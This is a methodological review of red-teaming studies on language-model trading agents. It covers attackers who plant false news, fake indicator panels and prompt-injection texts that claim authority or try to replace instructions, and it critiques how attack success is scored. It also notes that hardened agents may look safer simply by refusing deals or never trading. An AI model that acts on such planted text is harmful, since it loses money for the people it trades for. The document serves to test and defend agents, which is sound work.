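GPT-5.2's average attacker surplus of 39.1 makes it look the most robust model in that game, but the average is misleading because it includes games that ended without an agreement. Every agreement creates a total surplus of exactly 40. GPT-5.2's own average surplus was −13.1, so the two players together gained only 26 per game and must have reached an agreement in just 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models, but it lost about 20 on average in the games where it agreed.

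Wang and colleagues report that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics such as urgency, invented constraints and false claims about the rules, rather than on jailbreaks or prompt injection. Their examples make this distinction less clear. Of the 21 groups they sort the messages into, at least seven have a name or example that involves an attempt to override the target's instructions. The paper doesn't give the size of each group. The results do show that a search for profit can find such tactics without anyone listing them first.

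### Turning attacks into advice

Wang and colleagues also used the successful attacks to improve the targets. They gave the target model transcripts of the most damaging games, and it summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules. They then put these rules at the start of the target's prompt and replayed the games against the same attacker.

Without the rules, the six targets' average surplus in ultimatum bargaining ranged from −25 to −2.4. With them, it ranged from 1.6 to 9.3. In the auction, the attacker no longer won with a surplus of 25 or more.

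But a target that refused every offer in ultimatum bargaining would have a surplus of zero, so refusal alone could account for more than half of the improvement in five of the six models. The hardened targets' surplus also remained far below 20, their share in an even split. To show that the targets still made good deals, Wang and colleagues would have needed to test them against honest partners as well. Similarly, a trading agent could resist manipulated news by ignoring all news, which wouldn't show that it trades well.

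The hardened targets also faced the attacker that had produced the rules, whereas a real attacker would try something new. Wang and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that in preliminary tests with a retrained attacker, most hardened targets continued to do well but a minority needed further rounds of training.

### Using profit in a news test

An attacker who plants false news could use the same search, varying the news items and keeping the most profitable ones. This would discard attacks that change trades without benefiting anyone. It would also find harmful texts that fit none of AutoRedTrader's categories.

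This is much harder in markets than in the games. The games have fixed payoffs, so 20 of them were enough to reveal large differences. In a market, ordinary price moves can easily outweigh the effect of one false item. One StockBench agent's results had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, a tester would need about 240 clean runs and 240 attacked runs for each variant to detect a one-point loss reliably. Comparing individual decisions takes far less testing, which is a good reason for AutoRedTrader to count changed trades.

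The tester must also decide whether the search should maximise the attacker's profit or the agent's loss. In a historical replay, the agent's orders don't move prices, so an attacker can't profit by trading ahead of them. The search could still maximise the agent's loss, but it would then reward news that happened to be well timed for the recorded prices. For example, it might learn to trigger sales just before the price rose in one particular month. In a simulated exchange, the attacker can hold a position and profit from the price moves its news causes.

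### Fixed texts

Wang and Saxena avoid these problems because their 62 fixed texts involve no search. For 25 of the texts, they chose five ways to manipulate an agent and wrote five versions of each. The other 37 imitate events that move prices, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. To choose these events, Wang and Saxena surveyed about 130 types and kept those with a documented price effect of roughly 2% or more that could plausibly appear in a short post. They then checked the direction and rough size of each effect against past news.

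One test with GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.0005, so 10,000 would cost around $5. By comparison, if both of its filters are language models, AutoRedTrader needs at least three model calls to alter and check a single item, and more if it rewrites the text or starts again. Writing good fixed texts takes more human work, but the tester does it only once.

Fixed texts are also better for comparisons. Every agent faces the same items, so a difference between two models can't come from a search happening to find stronger manipulations against one of them. The tester can also rerun the set after a software update to see whether the agent has improved. But a developer can train or instruct an agent to resist those particular texts, which raises its score even if new wording would still fool it.

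Wang and Saxena list their fixed, unoptimised attack set as a limitation of their study. In some later tests, however, they selected the texts that had worked best against the first agent and tried them on other models. Those tests show whether successful texts transfer, but they may miss texts that work only on the other models.

A success with a fixed text is strong evidence that the agent is vulnerable, since the attacker needed no practice on it. Two of the texts succeeded on all 15 stocks in the main test, so searching for better ones could not have raised the success rate. An adaptive attack is most useful when fixed texts fail, because the agent may be robust or the texts may be poor. The tester should report how many attempts the attack made, since an agent that withstands a thousand attempts has been tested more thoroughly than one that withstands ten.

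AutoRedTrader still seems to be the only published generator of false news that learns from a trading agent's decisions. Wang and Saxena's October 2026 review of related attacks describes no other that uses such feedback. Research on automated attacks in finance has continued in other directions. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), for instance, uses prompts about financial misconduct to find security failures in language models, and doesn't measure effects on trades.

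## Scoring an attack

A trade may differ between the clean and attacked runs because of the false news, chance, or an earlier changed trade. A useful score has to separate these causes.

### Four measures on the same five days

Published tests use four main measures:

- **Misinformation exposure rate (MER)** = manipulated items the agent retrieved ÷ all items it retrieved
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** = decisions that differ from the clean run ÷ all decisions
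- **Direction match** = changed decisions that went the way the attacker wanted ÷ all changed decisions
- **Change in return** = return in the attacked run − return in the clean run, in percentage points

Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 in cash and makes one decision each morning. "Buy" puts all the money into one asset, "sell" turns everything back into cash, and "hold" leaves the account as it is. The agent reads five news items a day. An attacker plants false bad news to make the agent sell.

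| Day | False items read | Clean decision | Attacked decision | Price change that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | Buy | Buy | +2% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | Hold | Sell | −3% |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | Hold | Hold | +4% |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | Hold | Buy | +1% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | Sell | Sell | −2% |

The MER is 16 ÷ 25, or 64%. The decisions differ on days 2 and 4, so the ASR is 40%. Only the change on day 2 is a sale, so the direction match is 50%. The clean account ends at $10,393 and the attacked one at $10,302, so the attack lowers the return by 0.91 percentage points.

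The attack did its damage on day 3, but the ASR does not count that day because both agents chose to hold. The clean agent was holding the asset and gained 4%, while the attacked agent was holding cash. Day 4 counts as a success for the attacker even though the agent was only buying back what it had sold. If the tester compared positions instead of decisions, days 2 and 3 would count and day 4 would not. The loss also depended on luck, since the same decisions would have left the attacked account 7.1 points ahead if the price had fallen by 4% on day 3.

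Studies define ASR differently. Liu and colleagues count a change of action. Wang and Saxena also count a change in the number of shares, though only 4.9% of their successes changed nothing else. Na and colleagues give the attacker a target action and leave out days on which the clean agent would have taken it anyway:

targeted ASR = days on which the attack produced the target action ÷ days on which the clean decision was something else

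In the example, the target action is to sell. Day 5 doesn't count because the clean agent also sells that day. The attack succeeds on one of the other four days, a success rate of 25%.

Leaving out such days prevents a misleading zero. When Wang and Saxena tested an agent that already owned the stock, the ASR was 0% because the agent was about to sell even without an attack. They attribute this result to the measure, not to robustness. But leaving out days can also leave very few to score. For example, Na and colleagues' 100% success rate for an attempt to make the agents buy Microsoft shares is based on three days.

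The targeted ASR also ignores days on which the attack pushes the agent away from the target action, so Na and colleagues add a measure of the net change in how often the agents take that action. With the Qwen model, one attack meant to cause purchases had an ASR of 40% in one team design and 52% in another, yet both teams bought less often than without the attack. Both had bought on most days in the clean run, and the ASR covered only the remaining days.

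Direction match measures whether the attacker steers the agent or merely disturbs it. In Wang and Saxena's tests with imitated events, 543 of 990 trials changed the decision, and 474 of those changes (87% of changes, 48% of all trials) were exactly what the attacker wanted. In another 60, bad news cancelled a planned purchase without causing a sale, which still helps an attacker who wants less buying. The remaining nine went the wrong way. An agent about to hold can switch only to buying or selling, so random changes would match about half the time.

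AutoRedTrader has no target action, so Liu and colleagues report no direction match. Any change counts as a success.

### AutoRedTrader's results

Liu and colleagues compared AutoRedTrader with three methods that other researchers had designed for different purposes. LIFE prompts a language model to write fake news, Pliny is a collection of jailbreak prompts, and AutoRedTeamer searches automatically for inputs that make language models misbehave. The team used each method to produce misleading versions of the same genuine news. They also ran five ablations, which are tests of AutoRedTrader with one of its components removed.

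The table covers all 60 days of Bitcoin trading. The paper does not report the counts or intervals, so the counts were calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals were calculated from those counts with a standard formula.

| Run | MER | Changed decisions | ASR | 95% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – | – | +23.50% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 16 | 26.67% | 17–39% | +22.27% |
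| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 13 | 21.67% | 13–34% | +44.18% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 10 | 16.67% | 9–28% | +52.73% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 9 | 15.00% | 8–26% | +39.86% |
| AutoRedTrader without bias text | 63.33% | 14 | 23.33% | 14–35% | +39.36% |
| …without feedback | 64.00% | 13 | 21.67% | 13–34% | +40.13% |
| …without content changes | 58.33% | 13 | 21.67% | 13–34% | +38.21% |
| …without filters | 63.00% | 11 | 18.33% | 11–30% | +34.61% |
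| …without rewriting | 66.00% | 11 | 18.33% | 11–30% | +21.64% |

LIFE had the highest exposure and the fewest changed decisions. Liu and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that false news must bear on the trade as well as reach the agent. MER is also a rough measure. It counts every altered item equally, whether the program reversed the story or only adjusted its tone, so an MER of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of what the agent read was untrue.

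The ASR column is less precise than it looks, because each ASR is calculated from 60 decisions and is therefore a multiple of 1/60, or 1.67 percentage points. AutoRedTrader's five-point lead over AutoRedTeamer is a difference of three decisions, with 16 changed against 13.

Even this comparison favours AutoRedTrader, because it edits the agent's system prompt as well as the news, while its rivals, as Liu and colleagues describe them, only rewrote news. A fairer comparison uses AutoRedTrader without the bias text. That version changed 14 decisions and leads the rivals by one day.

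### How much 60 decisions can show

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit an observed percentage. With an observed rate p, n decisions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 16 changes in 60 decisions, this gives about 17% to 39%. For AutoRedTeamer's 13, it gives about 13% to 34%.

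The formula assumes that every decision is an independent trial with the same chance of success. AutoRedTrader's days are linked, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. If changed decisions tended to come in pairs, so that 60 days counted as only 30 independent ones, the interval for AutoRedTrader would widen to about 14–44%. The intervals also cover only chance variation within one test, not how the attack would do on another asset or in another year.

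Both attacks faced the same 60 days, so a paired test can detect a difference between them even when their intervals overlap. It compares how often each attack succeeded when the other failed. In the best case for AutoRedTrader, its 16 successful days include all 13 of AutoRedTeamer's, so it would have succeeded alone on three days and AutoRedTeamer on none. If the attacks were equally good, three such days would all favour the same attack a quarter of the time, so AutoRedTrader's lead would not be statistically significant even in this case.

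By the same test, one attack must succeed on at least six more days than another for the difference to reach the usual 5% threshold. AutoRedTrader leads Pliny by six days, which is enough only if AutoRedTrader also succeeded on all ten of the days when Pliny did. It leads LIFE by seven, which is enough if it also succeeded on at least eight of LIFE's nine days. Liu and colleagues don't report on which days each attack succeeded.

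None of the five ablations differs from the full attack by more than five days, so none could pass. Liu and colleagues still conclude that every component contributes. The full attack had the highest ASR of the nine attacks in the table, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because it would happen about one time in nine if all the attacks were equally effective.

A tester would need about 1,150 independent decisions per attack to reliably distinguish a true rate of 26.67% from one of 21.67%. That is more than three years of daily trading in one asset, so in practice the tester would have to use many assets.

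A large number of trials can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang and Saxena ran 3,750 trials of false information in their main test, but these trials start from only 15 stocks on one trading day. Repeating the same prompt ten times adds little new information, so for the two texts that succeeded every time, they treat the 15 stocks as the independent units. This gives a confidence interval of 78–100% for the success rate. Counting all 150 repeats as independent would have raised the lower limit to 98%. Even the 15 stocks are not fully independent, because a good or bad day for the market affects most of them.

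### Attacks that made money

The full AutoRedTrader attack lowered the agent's return from 23.50% to 22.27%, a difference of $123 on a $10,000 account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single trade can change the return a lot, but still cite the drop as supporting evidence that false news can hurt results.

Ranking the attacks by financial damage would give a very different order from ranking them by attack success rate (ASR). Seven of the nine attacks in the table raised the agent's return above that of the clean run. These included all three rival attacks, and Pliny more than doubled the return. The lowest return came from the version without rewriting, which changed only 11 decisions.

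The clean return also needs a benchmark, which the paper doesn't provide. Bitcoin closed at roughly $23,600 on 1 March 2023 and $29,200 on 29 April, a gain of about 24%. The clean agent therefore earned about as much as someone who bought Bitcoin on the first day and held it without using the news. This return is little evidence that the agent's decisions were good, so there is little reason to expect a loss when an attack changes some of them.

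Bitcoin's price movements may explain the high returns. The price dropped to around $20,000 on 10 March before it recovered. An agent that stayed in cash until then and bought near the low would have gained about 45% by the end of the test. False bad news in the first week could have accidentally led an agent to do this. The paper doesn't list the daily trades, so this is only a guess.

Na and colleagues use two measures that handle this better. The first is the return above that of holding the same asset, calculated for both the clean and the attacked run. For the second, the tester takes the clean run, replaces one day's decision with the one from the attacked run, leaves every other decision alone, and records the change in the final value of the account. The average of these changes over many days depends much less on one lucky or unlucky week.

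### Decisions that change without an attack

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If an agent facing a close decision buys 60% of the time and holds 40% of the time, two clean runs will disagree on 48% of such decisions. If one day in five involves a decision this close, two clean runs over 60 days will differ on about six days. AutoRedTrader's scoring method would give an ASR of nearly 10% for these differences, even with no attacker.

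The remedy is a null control, in which the tester repeats the clean run and scores it as if it were an attack. If random variation changes a share v of decisions and the attack genuinely changes a share a, the observed rate is roughly:

observed ASR = a + v × (1 − a)

AutoRedTrader's 26.67% would correspond to a genuine effect of 18.5% if v were 10%, and 8.3% if v were 20%. Liu and colleagues report no null control, so nobody can make this correction for their results.

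*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula, for red-teaming in which a judge, often another language model, decides whether each attack worked. In its example, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system gets an average ASR of 60% and the other 46%. A trading test doesn't need a judge, but random variation has a similar effect. If two agents are equally vulnerable, the more erratic one will usually seem easier to attack.

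Wang and Saxena ran a null control, repeating the clean prompt ten times for each of the 15 stocks, and found no changes in 150 repeats. The true rate of change for those prompts could be as high as about 2%, but that is negligible compared with an attack success rate of 62%.

That result doesn't carry over to AutoRedTrader. Wang and Saxena's agent makes one model call, has no memory, and runs at a temperature of 0.1, near the lowest setting for randomness in a model's answers. AutoRedTrader's agent also searches a memory, and if it inherits FinMem's random importance scores, it may read different items each time.

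A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee stable results either. Na and colleagues repeated their attacks three times at that setting on the same 50 combinations of asset and day, and the ASR for the same attack varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. They advise readers to treat differences of a few points as indicative only. AutoRedTrader's lead over AutoRedTeamer is about that size.

When an agent's clean decisions vary, a single clean run is a poor reference. For GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot change, Wang and Saxena ran the clean prompt three times and used the majority decision. The tester should then measure the null rate on additional clean runs, separate from those used to set the reference.

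A null control does not rule out the possibility that adding any text to the prompt would have changed the decision. Wang and Saxena acknowledge this limit of their own control. A tester can address this by adding a placebo, a genuine but unimportant news item of the same length as the attack text and in the same place.

One of AutoRedTrader's ablations is close to a placebo test because it removes the content changes and relies on rewriting alone. If it used the published rewriting prompts, which require the model to keep all the information in the text, most of its "misinformation" was genuine news in a different style. It still changed 13 decisions, compared with 16 for the full attack. The bias text in the system prompt may have caused some of those changes, and random variation or the extra copies of each story may have caused others. False content may therefore account for much less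 of the 26.67% than the name "attack success rate" suggests.

### Starting each day from the same state

In a continuous test, the two agents hold different assets after the first trade on which they differ. The next morning, one is deciding whether to keep Bitcoin and the other whether to buy it, so their decisions can differ even if neither reads any more false news.

One deception can then count twice, as on days 2 and 4 of the example. The count can also be too low, because two agents with different holdings may both choose to hold.

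To avoid this, the tester can branch each day from a saved state:

1. Run the clean agent through the whole period. Before each decision, save its cash, holdings and memories, along with any instructions that depend on past results.
2. For each day, load two copies of that state and add the false news to only one.
3. Record both decisions, then discard the copies. Repeat this several times to measure random variation.
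4. Move on to the next day's saved clean state, whatever the attacked copy did.

With five repeats, a 60-day test needs 600 decisions beyond the original clean run. At Wang and Saxena's price of about $0.0005 per decision, the test would cost about 30 cents for a simple agent. An agent that makes many model calls per decision would cost far more.

Wang and Saxena's trials follow this principle, since each is a single decision from a fixed prompt. In their review of published agent designs, they used a similar method to study how models behave in a crash. They built 108 market snapshots by combining nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6%, with three stocks and two positions, one just bought and one losing 3%. Each combination appeared once with no headline and once with an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. They ran each snapshot three times on each of three models.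 A tester can compare the two versions directly because only the headline differs. The method also covers situations that a two-month replay might never reach, such as a losing position in a collapsing market.

A tester who cares about long campaigns should also run the continuous test and report both results. If false news changes far more decisions in the continuous test, the extra changes probably come from the agent's memory and holdings rather than from that day's news.

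### The agent that never trades

An agent that holds every day has an ASR of 0%, so inactivity can look like robustness, as it apparently did in TraderBench. The choice of clean run can hide inactivity. Wang and Saxena compared teams of agents with a single agent and at first scored all of them against the single agent's clean decisions, which would have made a team that rarely traded look as if it were filtering out attacks. They noticed this and rescored 600 attacked runs against each team's own clean decisions. The ASR rose from 74.5% to 83.5% for a team that debated before trading, but only from 9.0% to 9.5% for the most resistant team.

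They also checked whether the resistant team was simply passive. In the clean run, it traded one of eight stocks, the same as the single agent. They note that one trade in eight is too few to rule out a small difference.

A tester should therefore report how often the agent trades in the clean run. It also helps to add a positive control, in which the agent reads genuine reports of major events from the test period, such as a takeover or a fraud charge. If these reports don't change its trades either, a low ASR is no evidence that it can resist deception.

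### When changing the trade is the right response

ASR counts a sale prompted by a believable false report as a success for the attacker, even though the agent may be doing its job. For this reason, I think ASR should not be treated as an error rate. With null controls and a shared starting state, it can still estimate how often a planted text determines what an agent does with someone else's money. The owner of that money needs this estimate even if the agent did nothing wrong.

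It follows that a lower ASR isn't always better. Compare three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Trades changed by false news | Trades changed by similar genuine news |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% |
| B | 10% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 60% |

Attacks succeed least often against Agent B, but it hardly uses the news. Agent C is the most useful because it responds to genuine reports three times as often as to false ones. Wang and Saxena therefore want to compare defences by their attack success rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

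The objection is much weaker when the agent already has the facts it needs to reject a story. AutoRedTrader's number edits can misstate a price by half while the real price is in the agent's market data. Wang and Saxena's fake indicator panels appear in the same prompt as the real indicators. An agent that believes the false figures has misjudged evidence it already had. A tester should score these items separately from claims that nothing in the prompt contradicts, because the owner can fix these errors by improving how the agent checks its data, while errors on uncontradicted claims require better information about where news comes from.

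### Comparing scores from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures that quantity validly. They show that a published comparison of two jailbreaks fails the first condition. One jailbreak scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, and the other scored 31% with one attempt at each. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

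The same problem arises in trading tests when a study reports the best result over many stocks or texts. In Wang and Saxena's tests with 22 imitated events, the attack always worked on at least one stock per event, so every event had a worst-case ASR of 100%, while the averages ranged from 22% to 87%. The worst case is relevant if an attacker can choose the target, but the average is a better measure of an owner's typical risk.

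Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that testers often cannot fix such mismatches later unless they kept detailed records. For a trading test, that means saving every decision, the items the agent read and the state it started from.

### A checklist for a reported score

The table applies the main questions to the two studies with the most detailed results on false news. The answers for Wang and Saxena refer to their main test unless stated otherwise.

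| Question | Liu and colleagues | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model runs the agent? | Not stated | GPT-4o-mini |
| What can the attacker change? | The news store and the system prompt | One text in the agent's prompt |
| What counts as a success? | A different action | A different action or number of shares |
| Are the attack's settings stated? | No filter thresholds, retry limit or learning strength | Fixed texts with no filters, some of them published |
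| How many runs were there? | Not stated | Ten for each text and stock |
| How often do clean decisions change by themselves? | Not reported | 0 of 150 repeats |
| Is there a placebo text? | No, though one ablation comes close | No |
| Do both decisions start from the same state? | Not stated, and unlikely in a continuous run | Yes |
| How many separate situations does the score cover? | 60 linked days of one asset | 15 stocks on one day |
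| Is there an interval? | No | Only for the two most successful texts |
| Does the clean agent trade? | Not reported | It buys 5 of the 15 stocks |
| Did trades move the attacker's way? | No target direction | 87% of changes, in the separate test with imitated events |
| Is there a return from simply holding the asset? | No | Not applicable to single decisions |

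## Which false news changes agents' decisions

A short false report of one damaging event changes an agent's trade more often than vague pessimism does, and far more often than a command to ignore its instructions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Fake News, Real Crashes*, for which Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions, most from their single-call GPT-4o-mini agent. Whether false news changes a trade also depends heavily on what the agent was about to do before reading it, which affects how to interpret several of the paper's best-known figures.

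### Five techniques and four kinds of prompt injection

The main test covered a single trading day and 15 American stocks, ranging from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum. The agent owned nothing at the start of each trial. It received real market data and ordinary news, with one attack text at the end. Wang and Saxena tested 25 texts with false information and 20 prompt injections, running each one ten times on every stock.

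| What the text did | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| *False information* | |
| Reported one invented fact | 79% |
| Presented a fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Presented several sources that seemed to agree | 62% |
| Gave a one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Described a change of mood about the stock | 51% |
| *Prompt injection* | |
| Claimed authority over the agent or gave it a new role | 23% |
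| Tried to replace its instructions | 17% |
| Tried to get around its trading rules | 9% |
| Tried to misuse its tools | 7% |

On average, false information changed 62% of decisions and prompt injection changed 14%. The agent has no tools, so the attacks on tools could not work as intended. Excluding those attacks raises the prompt injection average to 16%, which Wang and Saxena treat as the more conservative figure.

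The two groups overlap somewhat, because the false-information texts with one-sided evidence also instruct the agent to decide on that evidence alone. Leaving these texts out would raise the average for false information slightly, to 64%, so they don't explain the gap. Some of the other published examples also end with a trading conclusion, such as that the indicators point to a likely buying opportunity. The test therefore compares text that resembles market commentary with text that tells the agent to abandon its task.

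The low rate for prompt injection (14%) also applies only to these 20 fixed texts. In Na and colleagues' tests, override text given to the final decision-maker worked more than 95% of the time, so the low rate doesn't show that trading agents are safe from prompt injection.

### Faked events

On the next trading day, Wang and Saxena tested 22 texts that each imitated a different kind of event, three times per stock.

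| Type of event | Average decisions changed | Lowest and highest event |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | 29–87% |
| Managers, insiders and short sellers | 64% | 44–78% |
| Takeovers, buybacks, dividends and share issues | 58% | 40–78% |
| Options and market structure | 54% | 36–73% |
| The economy (one event) | 49% | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% | 22–71% |
| Vague narrative | 26% | 22–29% |

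Wang and Saxena conclude that the type of event predicts success better than the technique does. Average success rates span 41 percentage points across the seven event types and 28 across the techniques, but the wider range is entirely due to one type, vague narrative. Among the other six, the range is 21 points.

The design also can't separate the effects of technique and event. That would require presenting each event with each technique and counting the changed decisions for every combination. Wang and Saxena instead wrote one set of texts to test techniques and another to test events, and ran the sets on different days. The sets also overlap in content, since the invented facts in the first set are events, such as an executive's arrest.

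False good news changed more decisions than false bad news in every matched pair, and whether the news was good or bad mattered at least as much as its type. False reports of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while false reports of weak earnings changed 22%. A rumour of a friendly takeover changed 78%, compared with 40% for a report that the government would block a merger. Reports of buybacks changed 67%, and reports of dividend cuts changed 42%.

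Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent owning no stock. Good news can prompt it to buy, but if it plans to hold, bad news often gives it no reason to change its decision. This therefore doesn't mean that agents are more gullible about good news. Bad news might well change more decisions than good news if the agent already owned the stock.

### What the agent was about to do

Without an attack, the agent would have bought five of the 15 stocks on the day of the main test and held off on the other ten. False information changed 48% of decisions on those five stocks and 68% on the other ten.

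The fake indicator panels had the most uneven results, changing 91% of planned holds but only 12% of planned purchases. Wang and Saxena's explanation is that a fake panel easily creates a trade where the agent had planned none, but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support.

Wang and Saxena describe these panels as bullish, meaning that they point to a rising price, which suggests a simpler explanation. A bullish panel gives an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its decision, even if the agent believes every figure. The 12% is therefore poor evidence that the agent checked the panel against its real data. Testing that would require a panel that points to a falling price.

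The invented facts were the only technique that worked well in both situations, changing 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase. The two strongest were both bad news, which gave the agent a reason to cancel a purchase. A fair comparison would test a good and a bad version of each text against planned purchases, holds and sales, and report separately the cases where the text supports the plan.

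Some changed decisions might not have led to a trade. When an agent with no shares switches from hold to sell, the test counts this as a success. Wang and Saxena treat such a sale as opening a short position, but the agent's prompt mentions selling only as a way to close a position. If the account doesn't allow short-selling, a broker would reject the order. The paper doesn't report how many successes were of this kind. Comparing positions as well as decisions would avoid the problem.

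#### Why the score was zero for agents that owned the stock

In a separate test on five stocks, eight attack texts changed 58% of the agent's decisions when it had no position. They changed none when it already owned the stock, whether at a profit or a loss.

This agent was about to sell even without an attack, so a false report of an arrest would have scored zero whether the agent believed, doubted or ignored it. The zero is therefore not evidence that the agent resisted the report.

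False good news could have succeeded by persuading the agent to keep shares it planned to sell. Wang and Saxena don't specify how many of the eight texts were good news. If some were, their failure would be modest evidence that this agent sticks to a planned sale, but it wouldn't show how an agent that plans to keep its shares would respond.

Wang and Saxena tested that case in their earlier review of agent designs, using the market snapshots described in the section on scoring. Each agent started with 300 shares. Without a headline, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. After an unsourced false report of a regulatory investigation, it sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case. In nearly all of these sales, the agent sold all 300 shares.

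In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false report of the same kind of investigation changed only 29% of decisions. An obvious possible reason for the difference is that the agents in the review had shares to sell, but the two tests also used different models and prompts.

#### Cautious settings

How aggressively the owner instructs the agent to trade also matters. Wang and Saxena tested ten texts on five stocks with three versions of the trading instructions. The texts changed 70% of decisions under the aggressive version, 55% under the medium one, and 28% under the conservative one.

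The agent never changed its decision under the conservative setting on the three stocks it had planned to hold. False news still changed 70% of its decisions on the two stocks it had planned to buy. The setting reduced new trades but did not protect trades the agent already intended to make.

An agent can be cautious in this way without recognising false news. An agent with a higher threshold for trading may also miss opportunities after true reports, but the test couldn't measure this because it included no genuine major news. Yan and colleagues similarly attribute the stable returns of TradeTrap's procedural agent to its fixed structure, and argue that manipulated stories were still driving its decisions.

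#### Differences between stocks

Success rates varied more between stocks than between techniques, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Wang and Saxena suggest that an attacker gains more from choosing a vulnerable stock than from improving the text. The agent's planned action explains part of this variation. It had planned to hold all six of the most vulnerable stocks, but it had also planned to hold Microsoft, the least vulnerable.

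These rates come from a single day. In the test with different trading settings, which used another date, the agent planned to buy Tesla and Amazon, which it had planned to hold in the main test. If the planned action affects vulnerability, the ranking of stocks will change with the market. A tester would need to repeat the test on many dates before calling Amazon a risky stock for this agent or Microsoft a safe one.

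### Signs of credibility

The same claim can succeed or fail depending on its wording. Wang and Saxena changed the wording of five texts one feature at a time. When they removed either the apparent source or the signs of urgency from a false report of an arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Making the texts more tentative cut success by 60–80%, and changing their length made little difference.

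One study concludes that its trading agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself. Filtering out those signs would be a problematic defence, because genuine breaking news contains them too.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Each text was tested on only one stock, with five repeats per version, and the fall from 100% to 0% occurred with only one text. One phrase that Wang and Saxena count as a sign of a source mentions a trading halt. A halt is also news about the stock, so removing the phrase weakens the claim as well as its credibility.

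False news doesn't always need a named source to change a decision. In an earlier review, three newer models sold after a report that had none. In a follow-up with two of those models, Luna and DeepSeek, both also usually sold after false reports of a lower company forecast or a chief executive's resignation. For each combination of report and prompt, Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 cases and DeepSeek in at least 25.

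Research on forecasting seems to contradict the finding more directly. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 questions with known answers to test programs that search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The programs ran on small open models with 7–8 billion parameters, and the attacker could only add articles to the news collection. One false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts from one side of 50% to the other.

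Lu and Zhang then gave identical articles different publisher labels, which made practically no difference. With five false articles per question, the average forecast moved by 21.5 percentage points when the articles were labeled with major news agencies, 21.2 with obscure websites, and 21.4 with the outlets that appeared most often in the collection.

Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents give weight to sources and forecasters don't, but the two tests changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher label on each article and left in the quotations from named officials and analysts. Their program also condensed each article into bullet points before making the forecast, so the publisher's name may never have reached the final step. Wang and Saxena removed words from the claim, and their agent read the text directly. Both results could therefore be right. To compare them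 properly, a tester would vary the publisher label and the wording separately in the same agent, and check that both reach the model.

#### More news and contradictory news

Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines for three stocks to test whether a busy news feed would weaken the effect of one false item. The false item still changed the decision every time.

However, the extra headlines came from a pool of 12 general items about the economy, and none contradicted the false claim. A company's denial or a competing report would be a harder test, which Wang and Saxena leave for future work.

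*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the closest available evidence, from forecasting systems that use newer models. On 41 stock questions, forecasts followed the direction of a single false article 86% of the time. This fell to 44% when the system also received a false article arguing the opposite. Adding a genuine article instead made no difference, but Zhang and Stadie didn't choose it to contradict the false one. The content of the other articles seems to matter more than their number.

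The models didn't become more cautious when the articles disagreed. They mentioned the conflict in 83% of their written explanations, but the share of forecasts too small to act on was no higher than with one false article. Conflicting news might therefore change which trade an agent makes without making it wait, though nobody has yet tested this with actual trading decisions.

#### News about another company

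Wang and Saxena's agent did check whether the news concerned the stock it was trading. When they gave it texts that named Apple, Tesla or Amazon while it was deciding about a different company, only 7% of its decisions changed.

This average comes from only four of the 18 combinations of companies; the other 14 showed no effect. In three of the four, the agent was trading Nvidia, and between 24% and 38% of its decisions changed. In the fourth, news about Amazon changed 29% of decisions about Google. Some of this may be reasonable, because news about one large technology company can affect another. The agent's check therefore mostly limits the attack to the company named in the news, but it doesn't protect against false news about the company the agent is trading.

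The two strongest texts in the main test referred only to "this company", so the agent could have connected them to the stock because of where they appeared in its prompt. An attacker writing a public post could not rely on that placement. Wang and Saxena therefore tested both texts again, with and without the company's name. All 600 attacks succeeded, so the original result did not depend on the placement.

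### Marked and blended items

In most of these tests, Wang and Saxena placed the false item at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. No attacker would add such a label, so they also tested what they call blended presentation, in which the item appears at the start of the news as an ordinary headline. For this test, they ran the 12 event texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini three times on each of three stocks.

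| Model | Marked as adversarial | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in nearly half of the trials when the texts were blended into the news, but it appeared immune when the same texts were marked. Marking the texts made no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, so a tester can't correct marked results by adding the same number of points for every model.

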